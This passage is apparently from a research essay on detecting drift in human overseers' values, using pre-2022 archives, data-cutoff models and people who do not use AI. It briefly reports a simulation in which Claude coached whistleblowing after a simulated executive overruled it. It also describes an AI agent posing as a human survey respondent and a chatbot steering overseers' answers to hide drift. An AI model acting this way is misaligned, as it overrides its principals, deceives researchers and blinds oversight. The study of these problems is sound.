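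Public argument over more serious cases shows how people respond to events that no record from 2021 could include. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, and Futurism reported that this angered people. In February 2026, an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had chosen not to report the attacker's disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. Two months later, most subscribers to a Canadian business publication who answered a survey wanted chatbot companies to report suspected violence (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*). These subscribers chose to take part and were probably not the people who had been angry in 2025, so the survey doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

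Informed people also disagree about what an agent should do. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude raised concerns about an apparent company cover-up and, after a simulated chief executive dismissed them, coached an employee on whistleblowing. The Bureau allows that Claude may have acted ethically, but the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control". Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) class it as an alignment failure in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. If people who study such cases still disagree about them, a confident verdict from a 2021 model should carry little weight.

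### Who still doesn't use AI?

In the United States, people who don't use chatbots are still easy to find. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said they never use them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who do use them rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, although Pew changed the question in between.

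Far fewer people qualify if the definition excludes anyone who has ever used a major AI tool. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one, up from 50% in November 2024, which leaves 28% who had not. The Rutgers and Pew figures probably differ because someone who tried ChatGPT once counts as a user in the Rutgers survey but may tell Pew that they never use it. The stricter definition is safer for a comparison group, but it still doesn't exclude people who read the AI summaries above their search results.

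Age is the most obvious difference between the groups. Pew found that 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 58% of those aged 50 to 64, 39% of those aged 30 to 49, and 34% of adults under 30. Based on these rates and rough census figures, about six in ten non-users are 50 or over, compared with three in ten users. Weighting can correct for this because there are plenty of younger non-users.

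People's reasons for not using chatbots are harder to correct for. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave worries about their personal information, and 45% gave distrust in the accuracy of chatbots' answers. Only 29% said they did not use chatbots mainly because they did not know how. Someone who avoids chatbots to protect their privacy may well object to an agent that reports its user. Their verdict on the expense claim could then differ from an AI user's even if AI had never changed anyone's values.

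An archive of survey answers can help here if it recorded who gave them. Several survey organisations question the same people for years, so they may have answers from 2021 both from people who now use AI and from people who still don't. If the two groups already disagreed about privacy in 2021, AI use can't have caused that part of today's gap. This works only for questions the survey asked in 2021. For the expense claim, researchers would have to look for earlier disagreement on related questions and assume it carried over.

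The group is also likely to shrink. In Pew's survey, 5% of non-users said they were very or extremely likely to use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% said they were somewhat likely to. If all of them did, a group of 620 people would lose about 130, and those who remained would be the least interested in AI. More than two billion people worldwide have no internet access, and they are probably the least exposed. But they differ so much from most overseers in income, language and schooling that researchers could learn little about AI by comparing the two groups.

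### Influence at second hand

AI can also influence non-users through the people around them, and the best evidence of this comes from speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes, mostly unscripted conversation, for words that ChatGPT favours. Speakers can't paste a chatbot's wording into a live conversation, so words that turn up there have probably entered their own vocabulary.

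To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, the team combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected (95% interval: 22 to 63%). It was a little over 30% above the expected level in education and business podcasts, but 7% below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common than expected, though the rise was clear for only 13 of them.

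In a related experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Neither result isolates people who have never used AI. Science podcasters probably use chatbots a lot, and everyone in the experiment talked to one. People pick up words from one another, so some of this vocabulary has probably reached non-users, but the podcast data can't show how much. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in AI-favoured words in unscripted speech but no significant rise for "delve", and notes that some of these words may have been spreading anyway. A change in vocabulary is also weak evidence of a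 change in values.

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the expected level, as people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. People might also turn against values they associate with AI. Suppose that using AI raises users' approval of some conduct by 6 points. If the influence spreads and non-users' approval rises by 2, the measured gap between the groups is only 4. If non-users instead react against AI and their approval falls by 2, the gap is 8. Indirect exposure can therefore make AI's effect look smaller or larger than it is. A survey from 2021 has neither problem, which is the frozen record's main advantage over living people.

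### AI answers in survey panels

Researchers recruit many of their participants from online panels, where some answers may come from AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In later work by Veselovsky and others, up to 24% of workers did so even after researchers asked them not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

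Multiple-choice questions give people less reason to use AI. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of about 1,200 participants from the survey platform Prolific said they used AI to write or choose their answers, and 73% said they did not use it for such work at all. But people may not admit to breaking a platform's rules. In another Prolific pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, since they may have been looking up a word.

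Westwood's program raised the more serious possibility that some respondents are not people. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members for months. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

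In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents, then kept the five that best distinguished the people from the agents. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, that rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed all those it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

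Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found even less. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't shared it. Both studies still point to large differences between platforms, with Mechanical Turk by far the worst.

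Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, which is close to the kind of judgment a drift study would collect. Ratings averaged 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among the rest. Removing the failed responses lowered Mechanical Turk's average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the average for people tested in person. Some of the failed responses may have come from real people who paste in AI answers and sincerely think it acceptable, but those people don't belong in an unexposed group either.

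Even a modest share of answers from AI agents could hide the effect researchers are looking for. If real non-users approved of some conduct 57% of the time, and a tenth of the answers came from AI agents that approved 90% of the time, the group's measured approval would be 60.3%. This 3.3-point error is larger than the 3-point gap between users and non-users in the worked example. Researchers should recruit unexposed people from randomly chosen addresses and interview them in person. This costs far more than an online panel, but it reaches people who are rarely online.

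### Which substitute works for which job

The table rates each candidate on eight jobs.

| Job | Archive | Data-cutoff model | Unexposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a new question | Fails; it has only analogies | Partial; the answer may be an invention | Adequate |
| Give reasons under questioning | Partial; some writers gave reasons, but nobody can question them | Fails; it produces reasons that nobody held | Adequate, if the interviewer tests the reasons |
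| Learn new facts | Fails | Partial; limited to what the prompt contains | Adequate, but trying out AI ends their unexposed status |
| Deliberate with others | Fails | Fails; copies can only simulate a debate | Adequate |
| Represent a population | Adequate for a good survey, poor for general text | Fails | Partial; non-users are older and warier of AI |
| Follow background change | Partial; it shows trends up to the cutoff | Partial; a series of models shows trends in text | Partial; AI may have influenced them too |
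| Stay unchanged | Adequate | Adequate, if the weights are public | Fails |
| Repeat at will | Partial; researchers can reanalyse it but can't ask again | Adequate | Partial; people remember, tire and drop out |

An archive can replace living people for questions that a good survey asked before the cutoff, and is the better choice there because AI can't have influenced the answers. The only things a data-cutoff model does adequately are stay the same and answer repeatedly, and neither is much use unless its answers were right to begin with. On new questions, it can suggest what to ask people but can't replace them.

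For the expense claim, the most useful step would be to ask unexposed people now, while there are still enough of them, and store their verdicts and reasons with a published hash. The record would date from 2026, after four years of chatbots, so it could not show what people would have thought before ChatGPT. But it would give researchers in 2030 real answers to compare with, where they would otherwise have only analogies and a model's prediction.

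## Should earlier judgment have authority over later judgment?

Suppose the overseers of 2030 look up what people said about the expense claim in 2026 and find that they no longer agree. They would know that judgment had changed, but not whether to return to the earlier view. People have sometimes corrected earlier mistakes and sometimes lost something that earlier people understood, and a comparison with the past looks the same in both cases.

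### Two departures from the past

Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 4% approved. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans, and a year later approval was still only 20%. It reached 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Gallup changed the question's term for Black people more than once, but those changes could hardly explain a rise of 90 points.

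Younger people replacing older ones explains only part of the change. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was about 20 or older in 1991. In 1991, approval was 64% among people under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49, and 27% among those aged 50 or over. By 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved, so at least a quarter of them had probably changed their minds.

The other departure is the spread of eugenics, the belief that a society should improve its hereditary stock by controlling who has children. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907, and twelve states had one by 1914. Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* dates widespread popular approval to the late 1920s. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. At one time or another, 33 states had laws under which doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people against their will. No series of polls covers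 the rise of eugenics, so the evidence for what people thought comes from laws, court rulings and medical journals.

People at the time knew this was a break with the past. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), an article for doctors, described having children as "a right as old as the human race", which the law had until then tried to preserve. Supporters saw the break as a moral advance. *To the Rescue* (1915), about a rich widow's gift to the cause, said no humanitarian effort had ever equalled "this work of love".

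A reference frozen in 1900 would have flagged the spread of eugenics, and one frozen in 1958 would have flagged the growing approval of interracial marriage. The size and speed of the two changes don't show which was the improvement. The result also depends on the date of the reference. Because talkie's pre-1931 training text includes the years when eugenics was most respectable, the later rejection of forced sterilization might count as drift when measured against it.

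### The claims of the dead and of the living

In 1908 the English writer G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead". He argued that democrats, who refuse to deny people a vote because of the accident of birth, should not deny them one because of the accident of death. He also trusted the long-held beliefs of many ordinary people more than the theories of a clever few. That argument has some force for AI oversight, because a few companies choose the overseers, while a good archive holds the judgments of many more people, most of whom had no stake in the companies' products.

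Chesterton's own history supports him on eugenics, which he opposed in *Eugenics and other evils* (1922) when many educated people favoured it. But in 1958 the same respect for ordinary opinion would have meant siding with the 94% of Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage. Counting the dead as voters would also let them outvote the living whenever the dead agreed with one another, since by the usual estimates about thirteen people have died for every one now alive.

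In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth. It belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces while they live. He concluded that laws should have a time limit. Using a French table of deaths by age, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone, so he considered enforcing it any longer "an act of force and not of right".

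By Jefferson's figure, a record from the end of 2021 would lose any binding force around 2040, or somewhat later because people now live longer. He rejected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. He thought a law that expires by itself is easier to manage. A frozen reference has the same problem if overruling it takes the agreement of several committees, because anyone who benefits from the old verdict can delay the change.

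*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* includes Madison's reply that the living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the earth itself. He argued that people who benefit from these improvements owe something in return, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes of those who made them. Madison was writing about property and debt, so applying his argument to moral judgments is a stretch. But today's overseers did inherit some useful standards, such as the expectation that doctors ask for consent, from people who had seen what happened without them. That is a good reason to find out why a standard exists before dropping it, though it doesn't oblige anyone to keep the standard forever.

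### Veto, alarm or testimony

A frozen reference could have different degrees of authority over later judgment. If it had a veto, present judges could not depart from it. If it served as an alarm, a large enough departure would trigger a review. If it served as testimony, people would weigh it alongside other evidence when they deliberate.

The best argument for a veto is that overseers can't be trusted to notice if contact with AI has corrupted their standards, because they will approve of their new standards whether or not these are better. People who expect to drink hand over their car keys beforehand for the same reason. Of the three arrangements, only a veto would still work if every overseer's standards had drifted.

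A veto based on the judgments of 1900 would have blocked the forced sterilization laws, but one based on 1930 might have kept them in place, and one based on 1958 would have blocked the acceptance of interracial marriage. The value of a veto therefore depends on whether its date falls before or after a mistake, which the people choosing the date can't know. A veto may still be worth having for a few rules and a short time. For example, a developer could bar itself until 2030 from training systems to hide information from overseers, whatever the overseers come to think. That rule is a good candidate because keeping it too long would probably do little harm compared with the great harm that could follow from dropping it wrongly.

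An alarm doesn't require anyone to know in advance which changes are good. It would have gone off in both historical cases, but it leads only to a review, so a false alarm wastes some time and work. The outcome then depends on the review. Both changes came before the Supreme Court, so there are two real reviews to compare.

In *Buck v. Bell*, the court had to decide whether Virginia could sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whose mother was already in a state institution. Witnesses called Carrie feeble-minded and her baby "not quite normal". Harry Laughlin, who had written the model for Virginia's law, sent a statement supporting the diagnosis without meeting her. Lombardo reports that the diagnosis was false, that a relative of her foster parents had raped Carrie, and that her daughter later made the school honour roll. The court heard none of this, because Carrie's own lawyer had conspired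 with the institution's lawyer to get the law upheld. In the 1967 case, by contrast, the couple's lawyers wanted to win, and the court ended the bans even though four-fifths of the public did not yet approve of such marriages.

A review is therefore of little use unless someone competent, with a strong incentive to win, argues against the change. In AI oversight, that person should probably not rely on the system under review for arguments. The panel could also include members of an unexposed group, since reviewers chosen only from the overseers may all have drifted in the same direction.

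After reviewers approve a change, it would be better to keep the original baseline alongside a new one, and to show later reviewers the change since each. Suppose a movement of 15 points triggers the alarm. If reviewers had reset the baseline after each approval, Gallup's polls about interracial marriage would have set off the alarm in 1968, 1978, 1997 and 2011. Each review would have considered only the latest step, and the same procedure could let a harmful change through in four steps that each look acceptable. If reviewers had never reset the baseline, the alarm would have stayed on from 1968 onwards, and people would have learned to ignore it.

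People who treat the record as testimony can ask how good it is. The 1958 poll looks weaker because it has no separate figures for Black respondents, as Carroll (2007) notes in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*. In 1968, the first year with such figures, 56% of Black respondents and 17% of white respondents approved. The 1913 article on sterilization has only one author, but it deserves more weight than that suggests because it identifies a protection that people were about to lose.

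But people can ignore testimony. Readers in 1913 could read the older view of sterilization, and states still kept passing the laws. Overseers who have come to accept flattery from a chatbot will probably find the stricter raters of 2022 old-fashioned and so give their verdicts little weight.

It seems most sensible for a departure from the earlier record to trigger a review, with the record used as evidence. The developer would also wait until the review ends before training new systems on the changed judgments. That wait needs a deadline because, as Jefferson argued, one generation should not bind the next. Such a wait would have delayed the spread of sterilization, but it would also have hurt couples by delaying the acceptance of interracial marriage. It is much easier to justify waiting a few months before letting a chatbot flatter people more.

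### Learning from the direction of change

A frozen reference captures human values at one point in time. Some researchers would rather use the whole history of those values, so that AI systems learn how moral views change and don't get stuck with the views of one period. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment in *ProgressGym*.

ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text, mostly in English, written between 1221 and 2022 and divided by century. Llama 3 models trained further on each century's text simulate the population of that century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. To compare the models, ProgressGym uses 5,104 moral questions, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, and reduces each model's answers to a list of 19 numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, as with word embeddings.

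ProgressGym has three tasks. In PG-Follow, an AI system has to keep up with the values of each century in turn. In PG-Predict, it should also get close to the values of later centuries. PG-Coevolve adds influence in both directions, so the AI system learns from simulated people, who then learn from its answers and from the next century's model. The score depends on how close the simulated people end up to the actual course of history.

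Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. The simpler one trains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other predicts future preferences and trains on the prediction. The researchers write a preference for the first of two answers as +1 and for the second as −1, and in the simplest version they continue a straight line:

prediction = now + (now − one century ago).

If the eighteenth-century model preferred the second answer and the nineteenth-century model the first, the prediction is 1 + (1 − (−1)) = 3, and the first answer counts three times in training. A more elaborate version fits a curve to the preferences from three centuries and predicts two centuries ahead. The table gives the best score for each approach.

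| Task | Full marks | Following current values | Predicting future values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Prediction did slightly worse on the first two tasks, including the one designed to test it, and scored higher on the third by 0.3 points out of 45. However, it did clearly better on the first two tasks under one of the two training methods, apparently because it was less likely to break the model. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

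It is also doubtful that the simulated populations represent people of their time. The models began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and a second modern model cleaned the old documents under instructions to put early English into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which reads like a present-day encyclopedia. The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. If the simulated centuries barely differ, a system can score well at following them by hardly changing.

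A bigger difficulty is what the second and third tasks reward. For these, the score at each step is

Σₘ max over *k* ≥ *m* of similarity(values, century *k*),

where *m* runs through the centuries. A system that matches the thirteenth century gets full credit for one term of the sum, while one that matches the twenty-first gets full credit for all of them. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they make no assumption about the direction of progress. But the formula treats later values as better ones.

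In the two historical cases, a straight-line forecast would have predicted both wider approval of interracial marriage and the spread of forced sterilization laws. Approval of interracial marriage rose by 16 points between 1958 and 1968. At that pace it would have reached 100% in 2018, not far from the 94% that Gallup found in 2021. The number of states with sterilization laws rose from one in 1907 to twelve in 1914, and at that pace all 48 would have had one by 1937. An AI system aligned with the values predicted for 1937 would have supported forced sterilization earlier and more firmly than the people using it.

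A past trend in values is not a reason to continue it. Qiu and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that developers have to align their systems with something, and that if they choose today's values, the systems will reinforce those values in users and may prevent changes that people would otherwise have made. Using predicted values is meant to leave people on roughly the path they would have taken without AI.

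That is a good argument against freezing the present. It supports following the predicted path only if past changes were mostly corrections of mistakes, and someone has to establish that separately for each kind of change. The researchers also concede that extrapolation struggles with entirely new moral ideas, which seem to have driven much of past progress. A trend is probably more useful as evidence than as a path to follow. It can show reviewers that a change began long before AI and help them look for its causes, but they still have to decide whether the change was good.

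### Training AI systems to match the record

If an archive records standards that contact with AI might weaken, a developer may be tempted to train its systems to reproduce them. Current models already learn from a great deal of text written before 2022. This training would go further by rewarding a system for giving the archived verdict on the same cases that people use to check the system and its overseers.

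A measure that becomes a target usually stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it also applies to training a system to agree with an archive. Before such training, a system that agrees with the archive on 80% of cases probably does about as well on similar cases outside it. After training, it may agree on 98% of the archived cases and still do no better on the others. Qiu and colleagues warn of the same risk when a system optimises a single flawed measure of progress, and suggest combining several measures.

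Developers could withhold some of the archived cases from training, but even then the score can mislead if they use it to choose between systems. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, each of which would agree with the archive on 80% of all such cases, and picks the one that does best on 400 withheld cases. The typical chance error in each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points.

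On average, the highest of 20 independent scores is about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. The version chosen for its high score would therefore appear to agree nearly 84% of the time, although it is no better than the rest. An outside organisation should hold the withheld cases and report results rarely, preferably after the developer has settled on a version.

Training a chatbot on archived verdicts also spoils their use as a check on whether its overseers' standards have drifted. A chatbot that has picked up the verdicts by accident can already hide drift by repeating them to overseers, and deliberate training would make this routine. The developer could then report that the overseers' standards had held steady, when the chatbot had been steering their answers toward the archived ones.

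Any mistakes in the archive would reach everyone who uses the system. If developers had trained chatbots in 1958 to match that year's poll, the chatbots would have advised couples across the United States against interracial marriage. Some people who changed their minds over the next decade might not have. Later polls would have reflected the chatbots' influence, and developers would have used those polls to train the next version.

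*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop with a mathematical model and simulations using language models. It predicts that people and AI systems that keep learning from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs. It also finds that the variety of ideas in real messages to chatbots dropped suddenly and lastingly after the release of new GPT versions. This fits the hypothesis, but a loss of variety doesn't show that the remaining beliefs are false. People also use AI to explore unfamiliar ideas, and it is still unclear how far this offsets the loop. Training on a frozen reference would make the loop worse in one respect, because later human data could no longer correct the part of the system that came from the archive.

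### Did the change come from better reasons?

Reviewers will want to know why judgment changed. They can look for new facts, arguments that have survived serious challenge, and people whose views had not counted before. None of these settles the question alone, and eugenics shows how each can mislead.

*Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* explains that eugenicists' statistics did not separate causation from correlation, or inheritance from upbringing. A family could be poor and ill for several generations without any hereditary defect. Yet in 1913 a large body of medical opinion held that insanity and "feeble-mindedness" were hereditary, so eugenics seemed to rest on new facts. Reviewers should therefore ask whether independent researchers have confirmed the facts behind a judgment and, if not, what happened to the judgment.

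In 1934 a committee of the American Neurological Association found no scientific basis for a sterilization programme, but the practice did not decline much until after the Second World War, according to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) reports that from the late 1930s supporters defended sterilization as a way of protecting vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy. That they kept the policy and changed the justification suggests the original scientific claims had never been their main reason for supporting it.

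Reviewers can use the same test on overseers. Suppose overseers in 2026 approve of flattering answers because they believe gentle feedback helps users learn. If a good study finds that it doesn't, they should change their verdicts. If nearly all of them keep approving and give new reasons, something other than the evidence probably led them to approve.

Arguments are properly tested only when opponents are free to attack them. Virginia's argument for sterilization won in court partly because nobody there seriously opposed it. The arguments against interracial marriage had plenty of defenders and still failed. In 1965 the judge who had convicted the couple whose case later reached the Supreme Court refused to set the convictions aside, reasoning that God had put the races on separate continents because he did not mean them to mix. Few people would now accept that reasoning.

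When groups that start far apart come to agree, that is also some evidence for the view they reach. In 1991, 33% of people in the American South approved of interracial marriage, compared with 60% in the West. By 2021 the figures were 93% and 97%. But agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently, and AI may make them less independent. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, three chatbots from competing companies moved people's values in nearly the same direction. If groups converge after 2022, they may have been persuaded by the same good argument or by very similar chatbots. A chatbot may also produce arguments that are wrong but too skilful for most people to answer, as Dai feared. Researchers could test for this by having another AI system argue the opposite side and seeing whether unexposed people who hear both reach the same conclusion.

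The remaining test is whether the change took account of people whom earlier judgments had left out. On interracial marriage, white Americans moved towards a view that most Black respondents already held when Gallup first reported their answers. The adoption of sterilization laws fails this test. Under Indiana's law, as *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913) describes it, doctors and the institution's managers decided whether an inmate should be able to have children, and the inmate had no part in the procedure.

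Reviewers can check whether the people a change leaves worse off had a real chance to object, and whether anyone answered them. Their objections need not block the change. Slave owners lost a great deal through abolition, and their objections were no reason to stop it. With flattering chatbots, the people left worse off would include users who made bad decisions after a chatbot praised their plans. Reviewers would have to seek out these users, because a panel of overseers who all enjoy using the system is unlikely to include many of them.
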